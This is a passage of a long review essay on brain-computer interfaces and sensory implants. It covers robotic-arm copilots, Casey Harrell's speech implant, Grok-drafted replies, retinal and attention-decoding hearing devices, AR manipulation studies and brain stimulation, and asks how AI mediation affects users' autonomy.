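| Paralysed from the waist down | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| No motor impairment (A) | 10 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| No motor impairment (B) | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| No motor impairment (C) | 12 of 32 | 30 of 32 |

Overall, success rose from 22 to 65 percent, but the man who most needed the help still failed on 22 of his 32 attempts.

The copilot did the grasping, which raises the question of how much of each success was the participant's own. A camera system looked for small cubes and the crosses that marked the targets. Whenever the arm came within 2.54 centimetres of the centre of an available cube or cross, it automatically picked up or put down a cube. With four cubes and four crosses on the table, an arm that reached one of each at random would make the right pair about one time in 16, or twice in 32 attempts. The participant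 succeeded in ten of his 32 attempts, so he was evidently steering the arm.

The decoder could also have learned to follow the eyes, because people look where they want to go and eye movements contaminate EEG. To guard against this, the researchers showed the training prompts for leg and hand movements at positions unrelated to the movement. When they later examined the decoder, they could not reliably recover the target's position from it.

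The trial can't show how the copilot would respond if a user wanted to do something its designers had not foreseen. The researchers told participants which block to move and where, and the software could complete only those two kinds of action. If a participant had wanted to nudge a block aside, the arm would have picked it up instead.

### Two years with a speech implant

NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* identifies the participant in the University of California, Davis, trial as Casey Harrell, who has ALS. Before the implant, he could communicate at 6.8 words a minute through people trained to interpret his speech, or type at 6.3 with a head-controlled mouse. According to *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, he has since averaged 56 words a minute at home and produced nearly two million words in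 183,060 sentences.

For the first nine months, a researcher had to be present whenever he used it. Once the trial's rules let his care partners connect the equipment themselves, his average use rose from 3.7 to 9.5 hours a day, and he used it on 364 of the next 397 days. Setup took about 20 minutes, after which he could go for up to 19 hours without further help. He talks with his family, sends emails, joins video calls and has kept a full-time job. In *Living life through a brain-computer interface*, he describes the first session as "pure elation", but says he also needed to control a computer mouse before he could work independently.

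These gains are themselves evidence about autonomy. A person who relies on an interpreter also relies on someone else's predictions, and the interpreter may have opinions about what he should say. The gains also don't depend on a change in Harrell's values, since he presumably wanted to talk to his family before he had an implant. Anyone weighing the risks of the language model in his device should compare it with the interpreter and the head mouse.

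The system largely follows the formula, though the engineers split the calculation differently. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimates which of 39 English speech sounds Harrell is attempting, or whether he is silent. Language models then search for likely word sequences in a vocabulary of 125,000 words, and words appear on the screen as he tries to speak. When he stops, the software processes the whole utterance again and a large language model rescores the candidate sentences, so the final version may differ from what he first saw. With the latest decoder, this second pass typically takes 1.8 seconds, including 1.6 seconds for the language models.

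Harrell can then correct the text by looking at buttons or moving a cursor. He marks it as correct, mostly correct, incorrect or having one word wrong, and chooses whether the system reads it aloud in a synthetic version of his old voice or types it into his computer. He can also spell words out, turn off a profanity filter, and switch on a privacy mode that stops the system from saving data.

In tests where he repeated sentences from a screen, the decoder got more than 99 percent of words right when he tried to speak aloud, at about 31 words a minute. When he mouthed the words silently, which he finds less tiring, it got 96.5 percent right at about 50 words a minute. He switched to silent speech at home, where he rated 53.3 percent of his sentences as correct from the start, repaired another 12.9 percent, and left 26.1 percent as mostly correct. The remaining 7.7 percent were incorrect.

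The gap between 99 percent and 53 percent is smaller than it looks, because one wrong word makes a whole sentence count as wrong. His utterances averaged about 11 words. If errors were independent, 96.5 percent word accuracy would make about 68 percent of 11-word sentences entirely right. According to the paper, home conversation was still harder than the tests.

Errors that make sense are a particular problem. One sentence that Harrell rated as mostly correct began "very decision because", which any listener would recognize as an error. Another read "he was also creating a video game for killer whales", which is grammatical and faintly possible, so a listener could easily believe that he had meant it. A language model makes plausible errors like this more common because it gives higher probability to sentences that people might say.

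His ratings also train the decoder, which continually adjusts to his brain signals using sentences he has confirmed. The researchers asked him to mark a sentence correct only if it matched exactly what he had tried to say, so even "cat" in place of "cats" made it incorrect. If he approved sentences that were only close, the decoder would learn to associate his attempts with words he hadn't intended. The narrowing in the urn model is less of a worry here because the retraining the paper describes adjusts how the system maps brain activity to sounds, not the probabilities the language model assigns to sentences.

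### Replies drafted by a chatbot

Bradford Smith, the third person to receive a Neuralink implant, has ALS and cannot speak. He controls a cursor with the implant and has used the chatbot Grok to draft replies on the social network X. Tangermann reports in *Nonverbal Neuralink Patient Is Using Brain Implant and Grok to Generate Replies* that Smith invited questions there and told readers he was typing with his brain. He later explained that he had asked Grok to turn text he supplied into full answers: "I am responsible for the content, but I used AI to draft."

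Harrell's decoder uses his brain activity as evidence for or against each candidate word. Smith's brain activity affects a draft only through the text he gives Grok and his decision to accept, edit or reject the result. Choosing one of four drafts would convey just two bits of information from Smith, however long the draft was.

Smith's statement makes him responsible for the posts, as a politician is responsible for a speech that someone else wrote. It does not make him the author of each phrase, and he doesn't claim to be. When a friend wanted gift ideas for a girlfriend who loves horses, Smith picked an AI suggestion, worded in his voice, to give her a bouquet of carrots. He told MIT Technology Review about it and called the idea creative and funny. He knew where the joke came from, so the influence on him was not hidden, though his friend may have thought that Smith had made it up. Nobody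 can know what he would have suggested without the menu, or whether he will still come up with his own ideas after years of choosing from such menus.

Nita Farahany, an ethicist at Duke University, expects a chatbot that mediates all of someone's communication to have an outsized influence on what they say, and eventually on who they are. "What you express, you incorporate into your identity", she told Scientific American. Smith's case neither supports nor refutes that prediction, which studies of ordinary writing assistants can test more directly. With Grok and the implant, he can produce synthetic speech at about the speed of normal conversation. Without that help, his replies would take minutes, and few people will wait that long for each one.

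### Acting before the user does

Nancy Smith, whose case is separate from Bradford Smith's, could have claimed every note her piano played but felt that she had played none of them. "It just seemed like it knew the tune," she said. *Machines That Translate Wants into Actions*, an earlier Scientific American article, helps explain why. Cells in the posterior parietal cortex, where she had her second implant, indicate the goal of a movement. A decoder can identify that goal within a couple of hundred milliseconds, while working out a movement's path from the motor cortex can take more than a second. If a note sounds before the player has consciously tried to play it, she has no effort to connect it with.

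Familiarity with the music could also explain her report. One of her melodies was "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", and practised pianists also say that their fingers play familiar tunes by themselves. To distinguish familiarity from the AI's influence, researchers would need to ask a player to change her mind partway through a tune and see whether the note she had first intended still sounded. That would also test her control more directly than asking how the playing felt.

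Changing one's mind matters more when a device decodes a decision. Richard Andersen's group recorded from the parietal cortex while a participant played blackjack. Some neurons responded to the value of each card, others responded to the running total, and some became active when the player decided whether to take another card. A device that acted on the decision signal might draw a card while the player was still reconsidering.

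Synchron's unpublished error signal, which appears just before a mistaken selection, raises the reverse possibility, that a device could cancel an act the user meant. Two preprints make part of the company's finding plausible. Hou, Iacobacci and colleagues (2025), in *Error encoding in human speech motor cortex*, found error signals in the brain region that speech implants record from. *Insular error network enables self-correcting intracranial brain-computer interface* reports that when an interface fails to follow the intentions of people with epilepsy, activity starts in the anterior insula, deep in the brain, and spreads to the prefrontal cortex. But these signals concern mistakes by the interface, whereas Synchron's would precede a mistake by the user.

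The benefit of automatic correction depends heavily on how often the detector raises false alarms. Suppose a user makes 1,000 selections, of which 50 are mistakes, and the detector catches 40 of them. If it also wrongly flags 5 percent of the 950 intended selections, it raises about 48 false alarms. Reversing every flagged selection would then leave 58 wrong outcomes, compared with 50 without correction. With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, only about 20 outcomes would be wrong, but the device would still have overruled the user nine or ten times when she was right. If the device asked her to confirm each flagged selection, it could catch the same mistakes without overruling her, but this would add some delay.

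Tom Oxley, Synchron's chief executive, asks whether a user might one day enable a feature that acts "on their behalf without their consent". Agreeing in advance to have typing errors fixed seems harmless, but it is less clear that this agreement would cover a case where the user changes their mind and the system mistakes the change for an error.

### Kinds of control and what they cost

van Stuijvenberg and colleagues distinguish two main kinds of control over a speech BCI. Executory control is control over whether the device speaks and what it sets out to say. Guidance control is the ability to shape how the speech unfolds while producing it. They also discuss veto control, the power to stop or retract speech after noticing a mistake, and doubt whether it amounts to guidance.

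Bradford Smith has strong executory control, because he decides whether to post a draft, but less guidance over its wording than someone who types each word. The UCLA participants guided the arm continuously until it was an inch from a block, but then could not control whether it closed its grip. Harrell has executory control over his synthetic voice, since nothing plays until he selects it. With automatic correction, a Synchron user might have only a veto.

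Executory control requires a reliable way to distinguish speech the user wants to voice from everything else. The motor areas that a speech implant records from are also active when people hear speech, so a poor decoder might mistake a visitor's words for the user's own. One remedy is a separate start signal, such as an attempted hand movement, which a decoder can easily distinguish from attempted speech. Another is to let the user read or listen to each sentence before voicing it, as Harrell does, but this slows conversation.

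Guidance is harder to provide. People often work out what they mean as they hear themselves talk. To steer a synthetic voice in the same way, a user would need almost immediate feedback, which would require faster decoding. According to the review, faster decoding would probably rely more on prediction, so the speech could differ more from what the user intended.

*Large Language Models as a Semantic Interface and Ethical Mediator* (Shenderuk-Zhidkov and Hramov, 2026) describes a more extreme version of this problem. If a system detected only a broad state such as frustration, a language model would have to guess whether the user needed help, was in pain or wanted to do something else. The paper is conceptual, with no data, but its reasoning follows from the decoder formula, since the expectation determines which message is chosen when the signal fits several equally well.

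Users don't always want the most control. Harrell chose the faster but less accurate way of speaking. He left more than two and a half times as many imperfect sentences uncorrected as he repaired, although he had no correction tool until more than seven months after his surgery. Making him approve every word would override a reasonable preference. The healthy volunteers who fetched food with robots generally preferred full automation. But *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* cites research in which people preferred more control, even though greater automation can perform better.

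The best setting probably depends on the occasion as well as the person. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues suggest fast settings for everyday exchanges with a carer and slower, stricter ones for decisions such as consent to medical treatment. Harrell is willing to let a wrong word stand in a chat, but he might not accept one in an answer about life support. With a stricter setting, the device could voice an answer only if the brain signal alone clearly favoured it, which would have protected the woman who tried to tell the nurse "no".

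### What case reports cannot establish

Harrell's case shows that a man with severe paralysis can talk and work through an implant for most of two years, but one case is not enough to estimate how often other people would do as well or how often AI would steer them. Even if researchers had followed 30 users and knew for certain that none had been steered, they could not confidently rule out a true steering rate of nearly 10 percent.

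Harrell's ratings also can't show whether the language model influenced him. He judges each sentence after reading it, so if the text had slightly changed his idea of what he meant, he would still sincerely mark it as correct. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues imagine a user who thinks "Yes, I guess that's what I meant!" The researchers had no independent record of what Harrell meant to say at home. For a sample of simple questions, he could select an answer with his eyes, which he can still control, before trying to say it. The researchers could then compare his selection with the system's text.

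The people in these reports also tend to have good signals. The UCLA team tested two other people with paralysis for one day each but did not continue with them because their EEG changed too little when they attempted leg movements. The team notes that these two might have done better with other actions. This selection made sense for a first trial, but it excluded the kind of user who would have needed the most help from the copilot.

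A user can also lose a strong signal as a disease progresses or the electrodes deteriorate. Harrell's recordings stayed stable for more than 19 months, but if his signal did weaken, the language model could keep his sentences fluent while supplying more and more of their content. Engineers who tracked only fluency might miss the change, so they would also need to log how often the language model overrode the signal.

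## Devices that supply sight and hearing

A speech decoder can change what other people think its user wants. The software in a sensory implant helps determine what its user sees or hears before she decides anything, so it can change what she does without altering her desires. If she never sees a café, she won't go in, however well she reasons about what she does see.

### From a camera to spots of light

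Science Corp's retinal implant, PRIMA, is for people with geographic atrophy, an advanced form of macular degeneration that kills the light-sensitive cells at the centre of the retina. Holz, Le Mer and colleagues (2025) describe how it works in *Vision Restoration with the PRIMA System in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD*. A camera on a pair of glasses films the scene, and a pocket processor adjusts the image. The glasses then project the image in near-infrared light onto a chip two millimetres square, implanted under the retina. Each of the chip's 378 pixels turns the light into pulses of current that stimulate the nerve cells behind the dead ones. The user sees phosphenes, which are spots of light produced by electrical stimulation of the visual system.

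The processor in a cochlear implant splits the sound from a microphone into frequency bands and sends the strength of each band to one of roughly 12 to 22 electrodes in the inner ear.

A camera image of one million pixels contains about 2,600 pixels for each one on PRIMA's chip, so software has to average most of the detail away or pick out part of it. Adding electrodes helps less than one might expect, because their effects overlap. Rastogi, Varshney and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Guidance for Out-of-View Object Search in Simulated Prosthetic Vision*, use a model of how phosphenes look. If we ignore the way phosphenes stretch along nerve fibres, an electrode's contribution to the brightness at a distance *d* is proportional to

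$$e^{-d^2/2\rho^2}$$

where ρ measures how far its effect spreads. With 100 electrodes half a millimetre apart and a ρ of 0.4 millimetres, each electrode adds 46 percent of its full brightness at its neighbour's position. Fitting 400 electrodes into the same area would raise this to 84 percent unless engineers also narrowed the spread, and neighbouring spots would merge.

### One street, three pictures

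Suppose a woman with a 100-electrode implant is walking to a bus stop. She faces a striped crossing, a cyclist in grey against a grey road, an electric scooter lying on the pavement, a neighbour waving from the other side and the bus stop pole. The table gives plausible results for three kinds of software. Edge detection finds sharp changes in brightness, object recognition draws the things it has learned to identify (here, people and vehicles), and task-based highlighting displays whatever seems relevant to a goal (here, reaching the bus stop).

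| In the street | Edge detection | Object recognition | Task-based highlighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped crossing | Bright, and takes up many phosphenes | Absent | Absent, unless her route crosses the road |
| Cyclist in grey | Faint or absent | A solid shape | Present if the software classes the cyclist as a hazard |
| Scooter on the pavement | A few confusing lines | Absent if the software only knows upright scooters | Present if it blocks her route |
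| Waving neighbour | Lost among other lines | A person, but not a recognisable one | Absent |
| Bus stop pole | A thin line | Absent | Bright |

All three pictures are accurate in that each phosphene corresponds to something in the street, but they would lead her to act differently. With edge detection she might step in front of the cyclist. With task-based highlighting she would reach her bus but pass her neighbour without a greeting. She can't tell what the software left out, because a dark patch looks the same whether the pavement is empty or the software has removed something from it.

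Researchers have been moving from the first kind of software towards the other two. *Semantic and structural image segmentation for prosthetic vision* (2018) used neural networks to reduce a scene to simple icons made of 1,024 simulated phosphenes. In *Deep Learning-Based Scene Simplification for Bionic Vision* (2021), Han, Srivastava and colleagues had sighted participants look for people and cars in simulated prosthetic views of outdoor scenes. They worked with Michael Beyeler at the University of California, Santa Barbara. His group later put 18 sighted people in a virtual street for *Static or Temporal?* (2025), which compares plain edges with highlighting relevant objects either all at once or one category after another. Showing one category at a time reduces clutter, but a cyclist can move a long way while the display is showing something else.

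These experiments can show which picture works best for a task the researchers set, but not which picture a blind person would want on an ordinary walk, when she may have no particular task or may change her mind about it.

### What PRIMA's users gained

Holz and colleagues report on 38 people, with an average age of 79, who received PRIMA at 17 hospitals in five European countries. The study had no control group, and everyone knew who had the implant. The researchers compared participants' eyesight before surgery and a year later. By then three participants had died, one had withdrawn and two were unavailable for testing. Of the remaining 32, 26 (81 percent) could read at least ten more letters on an eye chart than before. If all six missing people are counted as failures, the figure falls to 68 percent. The average gain was 25.5 letters and the largest was 59.

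These are large gains for a condition in which no earlier treatment had restored sight. At home, 27 of the 32 could read letters, numbers or words with the device. Landymore quotes Science Corp's chief executive, Max Hodak, as saying a patient in France had finished a 300-page novel. A person who can read a letter from the bank without asking a relative has gained autonomy.

The surgery or the implant led to 26 serious adverse events in 19 people, though most were mild or moderate and settled within two months. Participants' answers to a questionnaire about how poor sight affected their daily lives did not change, but the trial was too small to detect a change reliably, and the questionnaire may not suit people with such low vision. Science Corp designed the trial and analysed the data, although an independent board reviewed them.

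Participants in the trial also appear to have selected for themselves what to look at. Without zoom or image processing, their average acuity was 20/417, almost exactly the limit set by the size of the pixels. They did better by magnifying the image up to 12 times, which let them make out smaller print but shrank the visible area to as little as 1/144 of the original. They chose the zoom and brightness themselves, and knew that zooming in narrowed their view. The direction of their gaze also affects which part of the image reaches the chip, according to *PRIMA subretinal wireless photovoltaic microchip implantation in non-human primate and feline models*. Nothing in the trial report suggests that software picked out objects for them.

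On 22 July 2026, Science Corp. announced that PRIMA had received a CE mark, which permits its sale in 30 European countries. The company said it expected the first commercial implant soon in Germany, but the device is not yet on sale in the United States. In May, surgeons in Sydney had implanted it for the first time in someone with Stargardt disease, an inherited cause of central blindness. UA.News' *Science Corporation implants PRIMA in patient with Stargardt disease* reports that the patient saw a letter in the first training session and read a word in the second. For now, PRIMA supplies a small black-and-white patch of vision that fits several letters at once, which Hodak compares to "looking through a straw".

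### Blindsight has not yet reached a patient

Neuralink's Blindsight would bypass the eye and stimulate the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight. On 3 December 2026, Elon Musk wrote that the first implant was coming soon, but he gave no date and named no patient. According to Infobae, Neuralink had reported no human implant of Blindsight up to November. Ta Nea's *Blindsight* (2026), published on 5 December, still describes the first implant as forthcoming.

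Musk has been too optimistic about this before. Veja's *Neuralink, de Musk, diz que implante para devolver visão a cegos está* notes that in 2025 he expected the first implant by the end of that year or early 2026. In the most concrete public result, a monkey looked towards an artificial spot of light on at least two thirds of trials when the implant stimulated its brain. The FDA has granted Blindsight "breakthrough" status, but IBTimes UK's *'Superhuman Capabilities'* says that this only speeds up development and review, and that Neuralink has not shown that a human trial is recruiting.

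Musk predicts that vision from visual implants will resemble Atari graphics at first and eventually surpass natural sight. Ione Fine, a neuroscientist at the University of Washington, thinks such implants could help blind people considerably but doubts that they will produce anything like natural vision.

If Blindsight works, its users will depend on its software much more than PRIMA's users do. PRIMA's glasses have clear lenses, so users can compare the prosthetic image with their remaining natural side vision. Someone who has lost both eyes would have no natural vision to compare it with, and someone blind from birth, whom Musk also hopes to help, would have no visual memories to compare it with either.

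### Hearing aids that follow attention

Conventional hearing aids have trouble when several people talk at once. Software can increasingly separate the voices, but *Real-time control of a hearing instrument with EEG-based attention decoding*, by Hjortkjær, Wong and colleagues, points out that the device still needs a way to select which ones to enhance and which to suppress. Brain recordings can help, because the listener's brain activity follows the rise and fall in loudness of the voice she is attending to more closely than that of other voices. Software can reconstruct that voice's loudness pattern from the recordings, find the voice that fits it best and turn that voice up.

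Vishal Choudhari, Nima Mesgarani and colleagues tested this in four people who already had electrodes in their brains because of epilepsy. They played two conversations at once while the system adjusted the volumes. Nature Asia's *Turning up speech volume using brain decoding* (2026) reports that the system was 72.0 to 90.3 percent accurate at identifying which conversation a participant was attending to. *System Boosts Speech Volume Based on Brain Signals* (Uyeno, 2026) reports that all four understood more with the system on, and that each preferred it at least 75 percent of the time. The researchers then played the adjusted sound to 40 people with hearing loss, who also benefited, though their own brains had not controlled it.

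As a check, the researchers reversed the system so that it turned up the wrong voice, and participants heard less well. Li and He (2026), in *Closing the Loop on the Cocktail Party Effect*, accept that this shows the direction of the adjustment mattered, but say that expectation and practice may also have contributed to the benefit. They also note that nobody compared the system with good alternatives, such as a hearing aid that follows the listener's gaze. If that worked equally well, there would be little reason to record from the brain.

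At the accuracies reported, such a device would favour the wrong voice for about six to 17 minutes of every hour. An error might also sustain itself, because turning down the voice the listener wants makes it harder to follow, which could weaken the brain signal that would correct the mistake.

Some errors would be harder to spot. *CoupleFlow* (2026) warns that attention decoders may learn to rely on features of the audio, such as loudness, and ignore the brain signal. A hearing aid with this fault would favour the loudest person in the room. Since people often attend to the loudest person, the wearer could believe for a long time that the aid was following her attention.

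Even a perfect decoder could narrow what someone hears. In his dissertation, *Brain-Controlled Selective Hearing*, Choudhari measured a trade-off between how well listeners understood the chosen voice and how easily they could switch to another. The more the device suppresses other voices, the less likely the listener is to hear a reason to switch, such as her name at the next table. When participants in the closed-loop experiment switched voices on instruction, the system took 5.1 seconds on average to follow. Choudhari also found that people with normal hearing liked selective hearing about as much as people with hearing loss did, so the trade-off may one day affect far more people than use hearing aids now.

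*Brain-Controlled Hearing System Proves Itself in First Human Studies*, from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, describes a participant who accused the researchers of secretly adjusting the volume, although her own brain activity was controlling it. Like Nancy Smith at the piano, she had more control than she felt. Her suspicion was reasonable, because a volume change that follows the listener's attention can sound exactly like one that somebody else makes.

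A device can also try to change attention instead of following it. *A Brain-Computer Interface for Improving Auditory Attention in Multi-Talker Environments* (Haro, Beauchene and colleagues, 2025) describes an EEG system that gives listeners feedback to strengthen their attention to a target speaker. This could help people who keep losing track of a conversation. It also makes it much more important that the listener picks the target.

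### Why something is missing

Suppose the woman on her way to the bus stop doesn't see her neighbour. The software may have had no phosphenes to spare, or it may have failed to recognise someone half hidden behind a van. Or a company might have sold priority to shops, so that a bakery sign took the neighbour's place. No sight or hearing implant is known to select what its user perceives for someone else's benefit. Michael Klenk's account of manipulation requires an aim, so only the bakery deal would clearly count. In all three cases, though, she acts on a picture whose origin she can't assess, much as Truetemp acts on his thermometer.

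She could not tell the three causes apart, but each would produce a different pattern in a record of many scenes. Omissions caused by a shortage of phosphenes should become rarer when the street is quiet. Recognition errors should mostly involve objects the software recognizes poorly, such as scooters on their sides. If the device still showed the bakery instead of people when the street was nearly empty, limited capacity and poor recognition would both be weak explanations. An investigator would need both the camera's images and the stimulation patterns to distinguish the causes, and knowing the software's objective would also help.

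Every implant has to leave something out, but that doesn't justify leaving out any particular thing. Someone decided that people and vehicles were relevant and that birds, shop windows and graffiti were not. That choice may be sensible for crossing a road but a poor match for what a given person would like to see.

### What a richer display would permit

Augmented-reality headsets already alter what people see, in full colour and fine detail. In *Is It Real?*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave 26 people an Apple Vision Pro and told them they were evaluating apps for everyday tasks, but the apps secretly altered the scene. In one task, 22 participants mistook virtual building blocks for real ones and reached for them, which set off an advertisement. In another, virtual flowers made a rubbish bin look like a flower pot, and 22 participants gave up on throwing something away.

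Participants also chose between pairs of identical products. The software had added an attractive design to the more expensive one and an unattractive design to the cheaper one. For each pair, 22 or 23 of the 26 participants based their choice, or their explanation of it, on the added designs. Many did so knowing that the designs were virtual. Between tasks, 23 people walked around virtual obstacles such as a folding table, although only three believed that the obstacles were real. One explained that a virtual object might be hiding a physical one.

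These results come from a single session without a control group, and the shopping figure includes people who mentioned the designs but may not have bought the more expensive product. The ratings support the conclusion that an alteration can work very well without making an app feel worse. Wang and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that the most effective alterations also felt the best to use, since the main success rates barely differed. When participants noticed something odd, none of them first suspected deliberate deception.

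Wang and colleagues also describe SwitchAR, an experiment that covertly replaced the live view in people's headsets with a digital reconstruction of the same place. None of the participants spontaneously noticed the switch. Researchers can also influence movement without a headset. In *Reality Distortion Room*, Wilson (2025) projected changes onto the walls and furniture of a living room to subtly encourage people to move.

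The PRIMA retinal implant could not display a convincing brand logo in 378 black-and-white pixels, so its users are fairly safe from that kind of persuasion. But a device can leave an object out of the image at any resolution. Inserting a crude object may even be easier on a poor display, because a few bright dots can pass for a box when real boxes look the same. Better displays will help users spot such fakes, but will also let designers make more convincing ones.

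### Natural perception is selective too

People with normal sight and hearing also miss most of what is around them. We see sharply only at the centre of our gaze, and Griffith, Hess and McDermott (2026) note that people can fail to attend to the voice they intend to follow. Nobody can inspect the filters in their own visual system. Demanding that an implant show a blind person everything would be unfair, since no eye does that. The fair comparison is usually with seeing very little or nothing.

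The objection is a good answer to the claim that selection itself violates autonomy, but it is weaker against two differences between an implant and an eye. First, a sighted person who ignores her neighbour still has the neighbour's image on her retina, so a wave can catch her attention. If an implant's software has removed the neighbour, the user cannot see the wave. Second, a company can change an implant's filters overnight with an update, and its revenue may depend on them, neither of which is true of a person's natural filters.

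How much these differences matter depends largely on whether the user can change the filter. PRIMA's zoom is a simple filter that the user controls. *Gaze-controlled segmentation improves object recognition accuracy in simulated phosphene vision* (2025) describes a more capable filter that isolates objects according to where the user looks. Sighted participants in *FocusAdapt* (2026) also wanted this kind of control. They finished tasks faster and with less mental effort when there was less clutter, but they asked for a system that removed things selectively and left them in charge. They wanted to keep some objects unrelated to the task, partly for personal reasons.

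Users can independently check what an implant shows them with their other senses. Participants in the headset experiment found touch more reliable than looking for telling real objects from virtual ones, and many blind people already use a cane. Sound and touch can also carry information that would otherwise take up scarce phosphenes. Rastogi and colleagues had 19 sighted people search for objects through a simulated implant. Its narrow field of view often excluded the target, but the software always had the target's location. Flashes, beeps and vibrations that indicated left or right all shortened the search, and searches were about 25 percent faster with beeps or vibrations than with flashes. An implant could use a similar signal to alert its user to something nearby that it had left out, though it would have to do so sparingly on a busy street.

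The same cues would lead the woman just as efficiently to any target the software was set to find, so they can't replace a check that doesn't depend on the device. A cane will find a scooter on the pavement if the device leaves it out, but it won't find a silent neighbour across the road. The woman may only learn of that omission when the neighbour asks why she didn't wave back.

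## Brain stimulation, choice and what patients report

An implant that produces phosphenes can change what its user does by changing what she sees. Stimulating other parts of the brain may change what she wants, how strongly she wants it, or how readily she acts on it. Most of the evidence comes from patients awake during brain surgery, monkeys choosing between juices, and people with Parkinson's disease. Hardly any of it involves AI, but it gives some idea of what an AI could alter if it controlled the stimulation.

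### Urges that a current can produce

Surgeons removing brain tumours sometimes keep the patient awake and stimulate the exposed cortex to find the areas they must not damage. Desmurget, Reilly and colleagues studied seven such patients in *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans* (2009). Jarrett's *In search of the conscious will* (2009) reports that they stimulated the parietal cortex in three patients and the premotor cortex, which helps to prepare movements, in the other four.

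Parietal stimulation gave patients a strong desire to move. Stimulating the right side of the brain made them want to move the left hand, arm or foot, and stimulating the left side made them want to move their lips and talk. When the researchers increased the current, patients believed they had moved, although sensors detected no activity in their muscles. *Electrical stimulation produces feelings of free will* (Yong, 2009) quotes one man who first felt a desire to lick his lips and then, at a higher current, said, "I moved my mouth. I talked. What did I say?" Premotor stimulation made patients' mouths and limbs move, but the patients firmly denied that they had moved.

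Yong contrasts these desires with the urges that Itzhak Fried produced in 1991 by stimulating the supplementary motor area, which also helps prepare actions. Fried's patients felt an irrepressible urge that seemed to go beyond their own will, whereas Desmurget's patients spoke, unprompted, of "will", "desire" and "wanting to". People are presumably less likely to resist or report an urge that feels like their own.

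However, *Free will debates* points out that nobody tested whether the patients could tell an induced intention from one of their own. Researchers could test this by letting patients move whenever they liked, stimulating at random moments, and asking them after each urge where it came from. A wish to lick one's lips is also just a passing impulse, and none of these patients acted on theirs. A stimulator that produced such impulses would still be far from changing what somebody cares about.

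Stimulation can also stop an action without the person knowing. Fornia, Puglisi and colleagues (2020), in *Direct electrical stimulation of the premotor cortex shuts down awareness*, asked 12 awake patients to keep manipulating a small handle. Eight of them had to say "OK" while the movement was going well and "STOP" if they had difficulty. When premotor stimulation stopped the hand completely, patients went on saying "OK" in eight out of nine trials. When the researchers stopped the hand by stimulating the sensory cortex instead, patients said "STOP" every time. The other four patients answered just after premotor stimulation, and all said they had performed the movement correctly.

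The numbers are small, and Fornia and colleagues acknowledge that they included no catch trials to check the answers. But the striking contrast between the two regions suggests that stimulation can interfere with the brain's monitoring of an action as well as with the action itself. If so, asking the person what she did would not reveal the problem.

### Biasing a choice without aiming at one option

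In 2020, Ballesta, Shi and colleagues reported in *Values Encoded in Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Causal to Economic Choices* that electrically stimulating the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, changed which juice monkeys chose. This region contains cells that fire faster the more the animal values a particular juice on offer. Cells for different juices are mixed together, so an electrode cannot excite one group without exciting the other. One might expect a current that boosted both groups equally to leave the choice unchanged.

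It doesn't, because the cells adjust their sensitivity to the range of values on offer. Suppose a juice's value varies over a range $\Delta V$ during a session, and the cells' firing rate rises by $R$ across that range. If the current adds $r$ to the firing rate, it has the same effect as raising the juice's value by

$$\delta V=\frac{r}{R}\,\Delta V$$

As a made-up example, a current that added 5 percent of the cells' firing range would add 0.5 to a juice's value if that value ranged from 0 to 10, but only 0.2 if it ranged from 0 to 4. The current should therefore make the monkey choose the juice with the wider range more often.

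Ballesta and colleagues tested this in 97 sessions with two monkeys, applying a low current for one second while both offers were on the screen. In both animals, the bias tended to be in the predicted direction, though the correlation across sessions was modest. They sometimes ran two sessions in a row with the same juices and electrode position, changing only the range of quantities, and the bias usually shifted to match. The range of quantities on offer therefore helped determine which juice an unselective current favored. Someone who controlled both the current and the offers could in principle steer a choice without being able to target the cells for one option.

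When the monkeys saw the offers one at a time, a high current during one offer made them favour the other, apparently by disrupting the valuation. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa, 2022) reports that a very weak current during the second offer made choices less consistent without favouring either juice. The animals responded as quickly as before and made no more errors, so a casual observer would probably not have noticed the change.

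The effects are harder to predict in the ventral striatum, a deeper region that helps to turn values into actions. *Role of the primate ventral striatum as a neural hub* describes stimulation at 56 sites there. At some sites, stimulation made monkeys more likely to choose the first object they saw, and at others less likely, so an experimenter would have to stimulate a site to find out its effect.

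In Washington University in St. Louis' *New insight into how brain neurons influence choices*, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa, who led the juice experiments, says the same circuit probably underlies people's choices of careers and spouses. Those choices are very different from a monkey's choice between juices, because people make them over months and can write down their reasons and hear friends' objections. The effect of brief stimulation therefore has many chances to wear off. The monkeys' task is more like choosing what to watch or which suggested reply to send.

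### Small changes in people's choices

Researchers can now use focused ultrasound to reach deep parts of the human brain without surgery. In *Non-invasive ultrasonic neuromodulation of the human nucleus accumbens impacts reward sensitivity*, Yaakub, Eraifej and colleagues (2025) applied it for 80 seconds to a region that helps people learn from rewards. Their 26 healthy participants then spent about an hour choosing between symbols whose chances of winning changed from time to time. On other days, the same people had ultrasound in a different region or a sham session.

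After ultrasound to the reward region, participants were more likely to repeat a choice that had just won. They chose the best symbol more often, but also stuck more often with a poor symbol that had happened to win. Stimulation through implanted electrodes in the same region affected the same kinds of behaviour. Participants described no clear difference in how the real and sham sessions felt. They also had little chance of noticing any change in how they chose, because the sessions were at least a week apart and the odds kept changing.

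The evidence for changing people's generosity is much weaker. *Augmentation of frontoparietal gamma-band phase coupling enhances human altruistic behavior* (Hu, Moisa and Ruff, 2026) reports an experiment in which 44 people divided money with anonymous partners while a weak alternating current passed through their scalps. Participants chose the more generous option 16 percent of the time with the current designed to increase altruism and 15 percent with sham stimulation. The paper describes altruism as substantially enhanced, which is hard to justify with a difference of one percentage point. The analysis also used a one-tailed test, which counts only an effect in the expected direction. The p-value of 0.028 would be about 0.056 in an ordinary two-tailed test, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

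### Mood, impulses and personality after deep brain stimulation

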